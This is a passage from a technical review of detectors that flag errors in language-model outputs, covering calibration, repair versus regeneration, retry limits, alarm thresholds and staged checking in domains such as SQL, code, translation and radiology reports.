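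A simple rule that compares numbers and units caught every error of both types, but it also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a change to the thousands separator. Together, the rule and the checker caught 97% of inserted errors other than missing conditions, compared with 90% for the checker alone.

The checker flagged 20 of 500 unaltered passages from real Finnish translations, and Oksanen found a real difference in only one. Ten of the false alarms came from "tulee", a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, which the checker treated as "should". The other nine came from prohibitions that the Finnish text expressed in a positive or restrictive form. Before training, Oksanen had removed translation pairs that seemed to differ in obligations or negations. This probably contributed to the false alarms by leaving too few correct translations with such wording in the training data.

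### From inserted to natural errors

Other studies also found that results on inserted errors can be misleading. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, accuracy on inserted errors rose steadily during training, while accuracy on human-marked errors in real summaries fluctuated. Developers who choose a version of a detector by its score on inserted errors may therefore miss the version that is best at finding real ones.

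In machine translation, *HalOmi* (2023) compared natural errors with errors that researchers provoked by disturbing the model, and concluded that findings from the provoked errors would probably not transfer to natural ones. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes earlier work that reached a similar view. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested large prompted models on image captions. Gemini 3 Pro located inserted errors with an F1 of 64% but real ones with an F1 of 10%. The models ranked much the same on both, so inserted errors may still be useful for choosing between detectors.

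HalluPeer gives the clearest measurement of fine-tuned detectors. Lin, Yao and colleagues trained the detectors only on errors that a language model inserted into peer reviews, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Real errors caught | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 of 20 | 22.1% | 7% |
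| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 of 20 | 29.5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 of 20 | 23.1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 of 20 | 34.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 of 20 | 0.3% | 85% |

Training on inserted errors helped both fine-tuned models catch more real errors with fewer false alarms. But 252 of the best fine-tuned model's 272 flags were wrong, a precision of about 7%. On a balanced test set of inserted errors, its precision had been 87%. Most of the fall comes from errors being rarer among the real examples, which would have reduced precision to about 10% even if the detector had performed equally well. The rest comes from a rise in the false-alarm rate from about 13% to 22%.

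The researchers' choice of correct examples may explain that rise. They used only reviews that agreed with the final summary of each paper's reviews, so the detectors saw fewer unusual but correct criticisms. Some false alarms also came from reviewers who quoted exaggerated claims from the paper under review.

The ranking of small and large models also changed between inserted and real errors. A fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model beat every prompted model, including GPT-5.2, on inserted errors. On real errors, Claude Opus 4.7 missed three but raised only about three false alarms, which makes it far more useful when errors are this rare.

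Aristombayeva and colleagues had better results with news. They trained detectors on articles that language models had falsified, then tested them on 290 stories that professional fact-checkers had identified as false and 290 true articles. Average F1 over the two classes ranged from 82% to 88%. These detectors didn't receive a source either. The researchers found that some partly relied on signs of machine writing. The false stories also came from different publishers than the true ones, so style may have helped here too.

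All of these detectors learned from inserted errors alone, so the results can't show how much better they would have done with natural ones.

### New generators and new subjects

Detectors seem to work about as well when the errors come from a different model than the one used in training. Lin, Yao and colleagues trained a detector on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B and tested it on errors inserted by Mistral and Llama models. Detection F1 changed by at most about two points. Training on reviews from one machine-learning conference and testing on reviews from another also made little difference. But all the models inserted errors from the same list of types, and the two conferences have similar papers and reviews.

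Many published scores were obtained without even this check. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) reports average F1 scores of 92% to 96% for fine-tuned detectors on three dialogue datasets, but one model created both the training and test errors. Oksanen used different models to insert the training and test errors, and the checker still caught at least 93% of the four error types that involved wording. Its failures came from new kinds of changes to numbers and units. Detectors may therefore have more trouble with a new type of error than with errors inserted by a new model.

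### Calibrating on natural outputs

A detector trained on artificially common errors gives scores that are too high. If a share s of the training examples contain errors and the natural error rate is e, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

corrected odds = detector's odds × e/(1 − e) × (1 − s)/s

Suppose half the training examples contained errors and the detector gives an item a 90% chance of being wrong, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of items are wrong in practice, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%.

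The correction assumes that natural errors and natural correct items look like those in the training data, which the Finnish and peer-review results contradict. A more reliable method is to label a random sample of the generator's real outputs and fit two constants, a and b, to it:

log(corrected odds) = a × log(detector's odds) + b

The first formula is the special case where a is 1 and b depends only on the two error rates. The sample has to be separate from the training data, and the team needs a new sample if the generator improves. The team can also add false alarms from a further sample to the training data, labeled as correct. Oksanen recommends this for the Finnish wording that misled the checker.

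Labelling can take a lot of work because natural errors are rare. At an error rate of 2%, a team has to check about 5,000 items to find 100 errors. Checking only the items the detector flags takes less work but measures only precision. Recall is especially uncertain in small samples. A detector with a true recall of 86% would have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 errors in a sample the size of HalluPeer's.

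## Repairing or regenerating flagged outputs

When a detector flags an output, a corrector can repair the flagged part or have the generator regenerate the whole output. Repair keeps the parts that were already right, but it requires locating the error, at least roughly. Regeneration only requires the detector to judge the output as a whole, but the new attempt may repeat the old error or introduce another. The best measurements of both methods come from reasoning problems, database queries and program code, where software can check the final result.

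### Repair with the true error location

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues separated repair from detection by telling a generator exactly where its mistake was. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, one of the largest models of the time. The five tasks are artificial puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as they change places. For four of them, at least three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution and agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the labelling for the fifth task, closing brackets in the right order.

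The repair procedure, backtracking, works as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution, choosing the most probable token each time.
2. The system cuts the solution off just before the first wrong step.
3. The generator rewrites that step with some randomness, up to eight times, until the new version differs from the old one.
4. The generator finishes the solution, again choosing the most probable tokens.

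As a control, the researchers also backtracked from randomly chosen steps.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed (true location) | Right answers spoiled (true location) | Wrong answers fixed (random location) | Right answers spoiled (random location) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
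| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Backtracking from random locations repaired about half as many answers on most tasks, so part of the benefit comes from trying again. Backtracking from the true error location also made some right answers wrong, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. If only the final answer matters, flagging such a step is a false alarm.

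The figures given earlier, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 68.6% and a fall from 99% to 92.8%, are calculated from the object-tracking results, in which accuracy rose 43.9 points on initially wrong answers and fell 6.7 points on initially correct ones. With a starting accuracy of 50%, the change is 0.5 × 43.9 − 0.5 × 6.7, or 18.6 points. With a starting accuracy of 99%, it is 0.01 × 43.9 − 0.99 × 6.7, or −6.2 points. The gain disappears at a starting accuracy of about 87%.

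The second figure is rough because each task except brackets had only 45 right answers, so the 6.7% loss is three solutions. A generator that is right 99% of the time would probably take fewer wrong steps on the way to its right answers, so backtracking would spoil fewer of those answers.

Tyen and colleagues simulated imperfect detectors that gave the true location of the error a fixed share of the time and a wrong location otherwise. On most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers fixed exceeded the percentage of right answers spoiled once the detector was correct about 60% to 70% of the time. But comparing those percentages directly assumes that the generator is right half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the percentage fixed must be at least nine times the percentage spoiled to avoid lowering accuracy. For word sorting, it was only about twice as large even when the detector always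 gave the true location.

Finally, they trained a real detector by fine-tuning PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, on four of the tasks, and tested it on the fifth. It correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, for 6% to 38% of solutions. Unicorn, asked for the location in a single prompt, did worse on four of the five tasks.

That comparison favours the trained detector. When Unicorn checked solutions one step at a time, it scored 56% on object tracking and 38% on logical deduction, well above the detector's 38% and 6%. However, checking each step separately also led prompted models to report mistakes in more of the flawless solutions. GPT-4 with its best prompt beat the detector on all five tasks. The detector's best score was far below the 60% to 70% needed in the simulation. The experiment showed that training on one kind of error can help a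 small model find another, but not that such a model was good enough to guide repairs.

### A detector that names the type of error

In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to check queries in SQL, the standard database language. GPT-4o wrote the queries from plain English questions and later repaired those the detector flagged.

The detector's vocabulary has a special token for each of 12 error types, plus one for "no error". Five of the types are missing tables, missing columns, missing conditions, redundant tables and redundant columns. For example, if a question asks for students' names and grades but the query reads only the table of students, the correct output is the token for a missing table. The model can output only these tokens, so it usually writes just one or two per query.

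Before the model runs, fixed rules check for errors that a program can detect with certainty, such as a condition requiring "Complete" when the column contains only "Completed". The model then receives the question, the database structure, the query, its result and any errors the rules found.

Hong and colleagues obtained training errors in two ways. They damaged correct queries with rules, one for each error type, and kept only the versions that returned a different result. They also collected queries that a language model had got wrong. An assistant model received each wrong query with the correct one, named the error types and wrote a repaired version. The researchers accepted its labels only if the repaired query returned the right result, a check that needs no human annotator.

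Removing the second source lowered the detector's F1 from 78% to 68%, while removing the rule-made errors lowered it by less than two points. This fits the other evidence that inserted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones.

Repair takes two calls to GPT-4o. In the first, GPT-4o finds the parts of the query and database involved in each error and fills in a template describing the problem. In the second, it rewrites the query using these templates, which are ordered so that the most basic errors, such as missing tables, come first.

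The main test used 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark of difficult database questions. Execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the right result, rose from 55.87% to 66.23%. The detector's precision was 80.1% and its recall was 76.2%. GPT-4o fixed 53.9% of the faulty queries that the detector caught. From these percentages it is possible to calculate what happened to every query:

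| Original query | Flagged | After repair | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | yes | right | 278 |
| Wrong | yes | still wrong | 238 |
| Wrong | no | still wrong | 161 |
| Right | yes | wrong | 119 |
| Right | yes | still right | 9 |
| Right | no | still right | 729 |

GPT-4o initially got 677 queries wrong. The detector caught 516 of them and raised 128 false alarms. Repair fixed 278 queries, but the net gain was 159, so it must have broken 119 that had been correct. These counts are reconstructed, but they reproduce the published share of correct verdicts, 81.2%.

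That is a break rate of 93%. Hong and colleagues describe the rate as "empirically high" without giving a figure for their system. They explain that a language model tends to follow an instruction to fix an error even when there is no error. In this system, the instruction names a specific error, which may make the model less likely to leave the query unchanged. Ding and colleagues' second extraction prompt, by contrast, lets the large model decide whether a suggested pair of entities is related.

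At these repair and break rates, the detector needed about 63% precision to break even, so its 80% left some margin. False alarms reduced the accuracy gain by nearly eight points, to 10. If GPT-4o had left every correct query unchanged, the gain would have been 18 points and accuracy would have reached 74%.

Failed repairs were a bigger problem than missed errors. Of the 518 queries that were wrong at the end, 238 were errors the detector had caught but GPT-4o hadn't fixed, and 161 were errors the detector had missed. The other 119 were new errors.

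### How much of the gain comes from detection

Hong and colleagues conclude that detection quality directly determines how well repair works, but their comparisons suggest that the corrector matters about as much.

SQLFixAgent, an earlier system, detected errors nearly as well as ErrorLLM, with 77% precision and 71% recall. But it raised accuracy only to 58.7%, a net gain of 44 queries compared with ErrorLLM's 159. With the same detector but without the step in which GPT-4o locates the error, ErrorLLM's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 62.2%. When DeepSeek-V3 made the repairs instead of GPT-4o, accuracy was 65.0%.

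With a self-correction prompt, GPT-4o looked for and fixed errors in its own queries, but false alarms offset most of the gain. It caught only 205 errors but fixed 79% of them, probably because the errors it noticed were the easier ones. By the same kind of calculation, it fixed 162 queries and broke all 126 correct ones that it flagged, for a net gain of 36.

The fixed rules alone did slightly better. They caught 44 errors, or 6.5% of the total, but raised no false alarms, and the net gain was 39 queries. A detector with very low recall can therefore match one that catches several times as many errors if the corrector breaks nearly every correct query it receives. Running the queries and looking for error messages also raised no false alarms, but it caught only 3% of the errors because most of GPT-4o's faulty queries ran normally and returned the wrong data.

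The detector is also limited to the error types its tokens represent. On a separate benchmark of SQL errors, its accuracy was comparable to that of much larger prompted models in seven of nine categories, but it scored zero in the other two, faulty subqueries and operators, because none of its 12 tokens stands for those errors. The vocabulary has spare tokens for new types, but using them would require more training data.

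### The same repairs with a stronger generator

Hong and colleagues repeated the test with queries from OpenSearch-SQL, a stronger system that was right 71.4% of the time before any repair. Accuracy on BIRD after repair was as follows:

| Repair method | GPT-4o's queries | OpenSearch-SQL's queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Self-correction prompt | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| SQLFixAgent | 58.7% | 68.8% |
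| SHARE | 64.1% | 66.1% |
| ErrorLLM | 66.2% | 72.3% |

Every method improved GPT-4o's queries, but only ErrorLLM improved OpenSearch-SQL's. ErrorLLM's gain was 10.4 points with GPT-4o and 0.9 points with OpenSearch-SQL, or 14 of 1,534 queries. On the hardest questions, OpenSearch-SQL's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 66.2%.

SHARE, another repair system, finished at 64% with one generator and 66% with the other, although their initial scores were 15 points apart. The self-correction prompt shows the same pattern. This suggests that the corrector was replacing many of the original queries with its own, which helps only when the corrector is better than the generator.

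ErrorLLM's results also allow a test of the gain formula. The GPT-4o run implies that the system fixed 41% of wrong queries and broke 14% of right ones. Applying those rates to OpenSearch-SQL's error rate of 28.6% predicts a gain of 1.8 points, twice the actual gain. A stronger generator's remaining errors may be harder to find or fix, which would explain the overestimate.

The rates don't transfer well to other questions either. GPT-4o's accuracy was 75.4% on Spider, an easier SQL benchmark. At that accuracy, the BIRD rates predict almost no change, but ErrorLLM raised it to 86.9%. ErrorLLM also raised OpenSearch-SQL's accuracy on Spider from 85.0% to 87.0%.

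### Regenerating until the detector accepts

Rejection sampling generates new outputs until the detector accepts one. The generator's input doesn't need to include the flagged error, so this method avoids having a corrector change correct output in response to a false alarm.

Retries are essential if a missing answer counts as a failure. Iyengar examined a detector that checked software patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. With one attempt per issue, discarding the patches that the detector rejected lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of those patches were correct and there was no second attempt to replace them.

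With unlimited retries, a stricter threshold generally raises accuracy but requires more attempts. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives how far accuracy can rise as the threshold tightens, for repeated attempts at a single question.

The answer depends on the detector's ROC curve, which shows how its two error rates change with the threshold. Dorner and colleagues plot the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The origin of the graph is the strictest setting, where the detector accepts nothing. Close to the origin, the detector accepts only the answers it scores highest, and the slope s of the curve there is the ratio of the two acceptance rates. If e is the chance that a single attempt is wrong, the odds that the final answer is right approach

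s × (1 − e)/e

as the threshold tightens. If s is 2, even an unlimited number of attempts can only double the original odds. Accuracy approaches 100% only if the detector can accept some right answers while accepting essentially no wrong ones. The limit therefore depends on whether any wrong answers get top scores, and a detector's average performance doesn't reveal that.

The table below compares two invented detectors on a question that the generator gets right 70% of the time. "Attempts" is the average number needed before the detector accepts an answer.

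| Detector and setting | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, lenient | 100% | 50% | 82.4% | 1.2 |
| A, strict | 20% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 7.1 |
| B, strict | 20% | 10% | 82.4% | 5.9 |

The two detectors are indistinguishable at the lenient setting. At the strict setting, detector A nearly eliminates errors, while detector B uses five times as many attempts as it did at the lenient setting without improving results. Detector B scores some wrong answers as high as the best right ones.

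Early results therefore don't predict the limit. The limit depends on the curve near the origin, but with few attempts per question, accuracy depends on a different part of the curve, which shows how well the detector recognises the worst answers. Dorner and colleagues proved that when accuracy is still rising in early results, it may never rise again or may eventually reach 100%.

They saw a milder version of this in practice. Qwen3-1.7B answered grade-school maths problems, and two larger models from the same family, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored the answers. The two detectors gave the same accuracy with few attempts, but different accuracy with more. Both were prompted general models without task-specific fine-tuning, but developers could misjudge a small fine-tuned detector in the same way. Its performance with one retry would be a poor guide to its performance with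 ten. A one-retry trial is the right test if the system will only ever allow one retry.

### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

The main alternative to rejection sampling is best-of-N, in which the generator writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used this method with their maths verifier in 2021.

For N = 2, the improvement has a simple formula:

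gain = e(1 − e)(2 × AUROC − 1)

where AUROC is now the chance that the detector scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. With an error rate of 30% and an AUROC of 0.8, a second answer adds 12.6 points. Larger values of N depend on the whole ROC curve.

Rejection sampling generally gets more answers right than best-of-n with the same number of attempts, because it stops as soon as an answer passes and leaves more attempts for difficult questions. Suppose the generator is right 70% of the time and the detector is perfect. Best-of-two always uses two attempts and is right 91% of the time, since both fail 9% of the time. Rejection sampling retries until an answer passes, so it is always right, and it needs 1.43 attempts on average.

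Dorner and colleagues proved that this advantage also holds for imperfect detectors if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as the detector becomes more lenient. They also proved that both methods approach the same limit, so a different selection method can't make up for a detector that gives top scores to wrong answers. In their tests on two sets of maths problems, rejection sampling did better with few attempts, but the difference disappeared as the number of attempts grew.

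Best-of-N still has practical advantages over rejection sampling. The number of attempts is known in advance, and the generator can make them all at once. Rejection sampling usually makes them one after another, and it could run indefinitely on a difficult document unless the system sets a limit.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Another reason to limit retries is that a detector can accept faulty outputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied programs that language models wrote for two coding benchmarks. It used the benchmarks' own tests as the detector and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The detector never rejected a correct program, but it accepted some faulty ones.

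The share of accepted programs that were faulty rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the ones before it. This happened because tasks differ in difficulty. The generator solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on the tasks that remain.

An invented extraction example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that for 80% of fields, the generator reads the value correctly on 95% of attempts, but for the other 20%, perhaps from badly scanned tables, it does so on only 10% of attempts. The detector rejects 80% of wrong values and 10% of right ones.

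| Attempt | Fields accepted at this attempt | Accepted values that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 94% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 79% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 53% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 38% |

By the fourth attempt, nearly all the remaining fields are hard, and most values accepted from then on are wrong. Unlimited retries raise accuracy from 78% to 86%, whereas a calculation that treated all fields as equally difficult would give 94%.

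The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong value does. If a wrong value does as much harm as a right value does good, and a blank does neither, an attempt is worthwhile if more than half of its accepted values are right. In the example, the system should stop after three attempts. If a wrong value does four times as much harm, more than 80% must be right, and the system should stop after one attempt.

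Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit on attempts was similarly low in real data. When a wrong program was penalized four times as much as a right one was rewarded, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the calculation ignored the compute used. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The share of faulty programs rose much more slowly for some models than for others. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

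They also found that weaker generators benefit less from retries than you would expect from their scores. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be faulty if a weak model wrote them than if a strong one did. Several weak models couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. The faulty programs that passed also tended to follow style instructions less closely, so other signs of quality might help a detector catch them.

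Iyengar reports that, among wrong programs for one of the same benchmarks, only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. The tests' recall as an error detector was therefore about 98% for Vicuna-7B and 69% for GPT-4o. This result and the previous one can both be true because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so a program that passes is still more likely to be right if GPT-4o wrote it.

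### When the generator is the bottleneck

Better detection can't help if the generator almost never produces a right answer, as was the case for Llama-3-8B on about a third of the 128 maths problems in Iyengar's data. With more attempts, the limiting factor can become the detector's ability to recognise a few right answers among many wrong ones. Given thousands of attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems, but taking the most common answer, which needs no trained detector, gave the right result for only about 43%.

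Adding a second generator may not solve the problem, because models tend to fail on the same items. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B each solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. In one of Iyengar's tests, splitting the attempts between them raised success by 1.6 points, compared with the gain of about five points expected if their failures had been independent.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, describe a case in which the limit on retries mattered more than the detector. They trained a small language model to complete bracket sequences, then gave it sequences unlike its training data. The detector had about 1,000 parameters and read the generator's internal activations. They trained it on 792 examples, and it classified about 93% of new ones correctly.

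The detector checked the sequence after every token. When it predicted an error, the system erased the last few tokens and had the generator replace them, choosing the most probable tokens. The system could do this up to four times per sequence. On 10,000 new sequences, the average number of errors fell from 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling, and from 240 to 179 with a sampling method that excludes improbable tokens.

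Botta and colleagues then examined 225 of the remaining errors. In every case, the system had already used its four corrections, so even a perfect detector couldn't have triggered another. The detector may still have contributed to these errors by using some of the four on false alarms. But in a separate test on difficult sequences, the generator completed only 29% to 52% of sequences correctly from the points where the detector had triggered a correction, so most of those corrections were probably justified.

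Allowing more corrections with the same detector raised accuracy considerably. On sequences chosen because the generator had failed on them, accuracy was 33% without corrections, 60% with one correction that erased six tokens, 76% with two corrections, and 92% with four.

A more realistic test of the method had the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama write test cases for a Python function. With a trained detector, 71.4% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling method. A detector that gave random scores reached 66.3%, so the extra attempts alone contributed little.

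More complex detectors did not improve the results further on this task. Detectors with two, four or eight layers told correct from incorrect beginnings of an answer with 97% accuracy, compared with 96% for the single-layer version. The share of correct and distinct test cases was slightly lower with these detectors, at 68% to 70%, but the differences were within the margin of error.

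## Setting the alarm threshold and the cost of checking

Choosing a detector's threshold takes more than counting how many items end up right, because a missed error may be a hundred times as bad as a wasted check, or less bad than one.

### The expected-cost rule

Let L be the loss from an error that stays in the output, and R the price of acting on a flag, whether that is a person's time or another model call. Suppose the detector's scores are accurate probabilities and it gives an item a chance w of being wrong. Flagging the item costs R. With repair rate c and break rate d as before, it saves L with probability wc and causes a new loss of L with probability (1 − w)d. Flagging pays if

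wcL − (1 − w)dL > R

which rearranges to

w > (d + R/L) / (c + d)

When acting on a flag is free, this is the break-even precision d/(c + d). With a perfect corrector, it is simply R/L.

Suppose a reviewer charges $0.50 to check a field, fixes 90% of errors and introduces errors into 1% of correct values. If a wrong headquarters entry costs the firm $10, the threshold is (0.01 + 0.05)/0.91, or 6.6%, so a field with a 10% chance of being wrong should go to the reviewer. If the error costs only $1, the threshold is 56% and the same field should be accepted without review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule and also concludes that a single threshold for every field is generally a poor choice. Its rule assumes that a reviewed field has a fixed chance h of still being wrong, so review is worthwhile if w > h + R/L, where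 w is the chance that the field is wrong before review, R is the cost of review and L is the cost of an error. If h + R/L is 1 or more, review is never worthwhile.

Often a team knows only the detector's recall and false-alarm rate at a few thresholds, in which case it can compare the total cost at each one. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 items, of which 50 are wrong, and assumes a perfect reviewer who charges $1 per check. The last four columns give the total cost of reviews and missed errors for different values of L.

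| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags | L = $2 | L = $10 | L = $50 | L = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 1% | 29.5 | **$90** | $330 | $1,530 | $15,030 |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 82.5 | $113 | **$233** | $833 | $7,583 |
| Lenient | 90% | 25% | 282.5 | $293 | $333 | **$533** | $2,783 |
| Review everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | **$1,000** |

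Each setting is the cheapest at one of the four prices. The choice between one row and the next depends on the precision of the extra flags, not of all the flags together. The lenient setting catches ten more errors than the middle one and needs 200 more checks, so only 5% of its extra flags are right. It is worth choosing over the middle one if a missed error costs more than 20 checks. Reviewing everything becomes cheaper than the lenient setting once a missed error costs more than about 144 checks. *DATUM* (2026), which describes a system for making language models' spatial reasoning more reliable, plots this comparison for missed errors that cost between 1 and 200 checks. Its system stayed cheaper than full review up to a higher error cost than the other automated methods did.

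When errors are rare, most of the extra flags from a more sensitive detector are false, so using it is worthwhile only if a miss costs much more than a false alarm. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents at finding defects in financial memos. The team caught more defects but raised more false alarms. With defects as common as they were in the memos, the team was worth using if a missed defect cost at least 0.4 to 1.3 times as much as a false alarm. If only 1% to 5% of the cells had defects, the required ratio would be roughly 10 to 60 times higher. Even then, another setup might cost less. When 2% of cells had defects, the team was never the cheapest setup tested, even if a miss cost 200 times as much as a false alarm.

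Teams with a fixed number of review hours, rather than a price per check, should rank items by expected benefit per hour, not by the chance of error alone. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends a ranking that also considers an error's impact, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, and the cost of review. On its benchmark, with a budget to review 20% of the outputs, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by chance of error alone on the main measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on the exposure that remained after review, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can act on.

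### When a flag goes to a busy person

OpenAI chose precision over recall for the code reviewer it built into its Codex programming system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the quantity that each comment should maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Setting this to zero gives the lowest acceptable precision, (V + F)/(S + F), where S is the cost saved, V the cost of verification and F the cost of a false alarm. This is the expected-cost rule with S = cL, V = R and F = dL. F can include more than the harm from a bad edit. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a noisy tool, so a false alarm also reduces the value of later correct flags.

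Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. They did so after 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on code written by people. These rates are only a rough guide to precision, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. The reviewer is the same underlying model as the code generator, trained separately for review, rather than a small model.

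For checks used while training a code generator, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the priority. They accept more false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no person reads those flags. They warn against using the same verifier for training and for reviews that people read.

Automatic edits also require a high-precision detector if the corrector tends to change correct answers that are wrongly flagged, as GPT-4o did when it repaired database queries for ErrorLLM. Far more false alarms are tolerable if the corrector usually leaves correct answers alone.

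### Checking in stages

The first check's recall matters more when the second check takes little time or compute, because the second can remove false alarms but can't recover errors the first missed. If the two checks have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the combined recall is r₁r₂ and the combined false-alarm rate is f₁f₂. The second check's rates have to be measured on items the first check flagged, since those are harder to judge than average.

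For example, suppose 5% of items are wrong and the first detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. It flags a third of all items, and only 14% of its flags are right. A second, more expensive check of only the flagged items, with 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate on them, raises precision to 61% and leaves a combined recall of 90%.

Software companies already use static analysis tools as a first stage of this kind. These tools search code for possible bugs and raise many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) compared methods of filtering the warnings. The best method combined a language model with further static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while recall stayed high. The slowest model took one to two minutes per warning, compared with 10 to 20 for a person.

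**Radiology reports.** Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tested staged checking on 1,000 real reports in which errors were rare. They had excluded reports that doctors had already marked as erroneous. The models were prompted, not fine-tuned, and the study compared three designs:

- **One step.** OpenAI's o3 reads the whole report, looks for errors and rejects its own false alarms in a single prompt.
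- **Two steps.** GPT-4.1-nano, which costs about a hundredth as much per token, first extracts the findings and conclusions. Then o3 checks those.
- **Three steps.** After the same extraction, o3 lists possible errors, and a separate o3 prompt re-examines them.

Doctors then reviewed every flagged report. The last two columns assume that a radiologist paid $4.74 a minute spends one minute on each.

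| Design | Reports flagged | Errors confirmed | Precision | Model cost | Total cost | Cost per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 192 | 12 | 6.3% | $9.72 | $920 | $77 |
| Two steps | 164 | 13 | 7.9% | $6.85 | $784 | $60 |
| Three steps | 88 | 14 | 15.9% | $5.57 | $423 | $30 |

The three-step design more than halved the number of reviews without finding fewer errors. The differences between 12, 13 and 14 errors found could be due to chance. Nobody read the unflagged reports, so all three designs may have missed many errors. The saving in review time may be somewhat smaller than the drop in reviews suggests, because the remaining false alarms were mostly about subtle medical wording, which could take longer to judge than the mismatched dates and headers that the earlier steps removed.

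Human time accounts for about 99% of the total cost. An earlier version of the study, *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), assumed a fee of $3 per review, which lowers the cost per confirmed error to $49, $38 and $19 but leaves the order unchanged.

Because most of the cost is human review time, a cheaper model can raise the total. When Kim and colleagues replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini in the three-step design, precision fell to 8.1% and the number of confirmed errors fell to 12. Those figures imply about 148 flagged reports, 60 more than with o3. Reviewing the extra reports would cost about $284, while a cheaper model could save at most the $5.57 spent on model calls.

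Extraction also has to suit the documents. On a set of chest X-ray reports that other researchers had already cleaned, the two-step design raised 41 false alarms, compared with 22 for the one-step design.

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used two stages to label the first mistake in recordings of AI agents operating a phone. A detector read the agent's actions with up to ten screenshots at a time and flagged possible errors. A verifier then checked each one against what happened on the screen. Both stages used Gemini Flash 3.0.

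The verifier raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8%, while recall barely changed, from 51.6% to 50.8%. For every 100 real errors, the number of false labels fell by a third, from about 7.6 to 5.1. The first stage had missed about half of the errors, so these never reached the verifier.

Low recall was acceptable here because the labels determined where later experiments started. A false label would spoil an experiment, whereas a missed error only meant one fewer recording to use. An extraction system that must find most of its errors would need a more lenient first stage.

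### Choosing the share of errors to catch

A team may find it easier to say what share of errors the system must catch than to put a price on each one. ReDD, the system by Chao and colleagues that fills database tables from documents, sets its threshold this way. The method is called SCAPE, and it reads the internal activations of the generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B:

1. For each value the generator writes, the system collects the hidden states of the value's tokens at each layer of the network. It condenses them into one vector per layer by taking their average and their maximum.
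2. A small classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the value is wrong.
3. The system turns these estimates into two lists of scores, one for the hypothesis that the value is wrong and one for the hypothesis that it is right. If three layers give error probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the "wrong" list is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and the "right" list is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7. Low scores mean a good fit.
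4. Using labelled calibration entries, the system groups similar lists into cells. It ranks the cells by how seldom they contain the list for a false hypothesis compared with the list for a true one.
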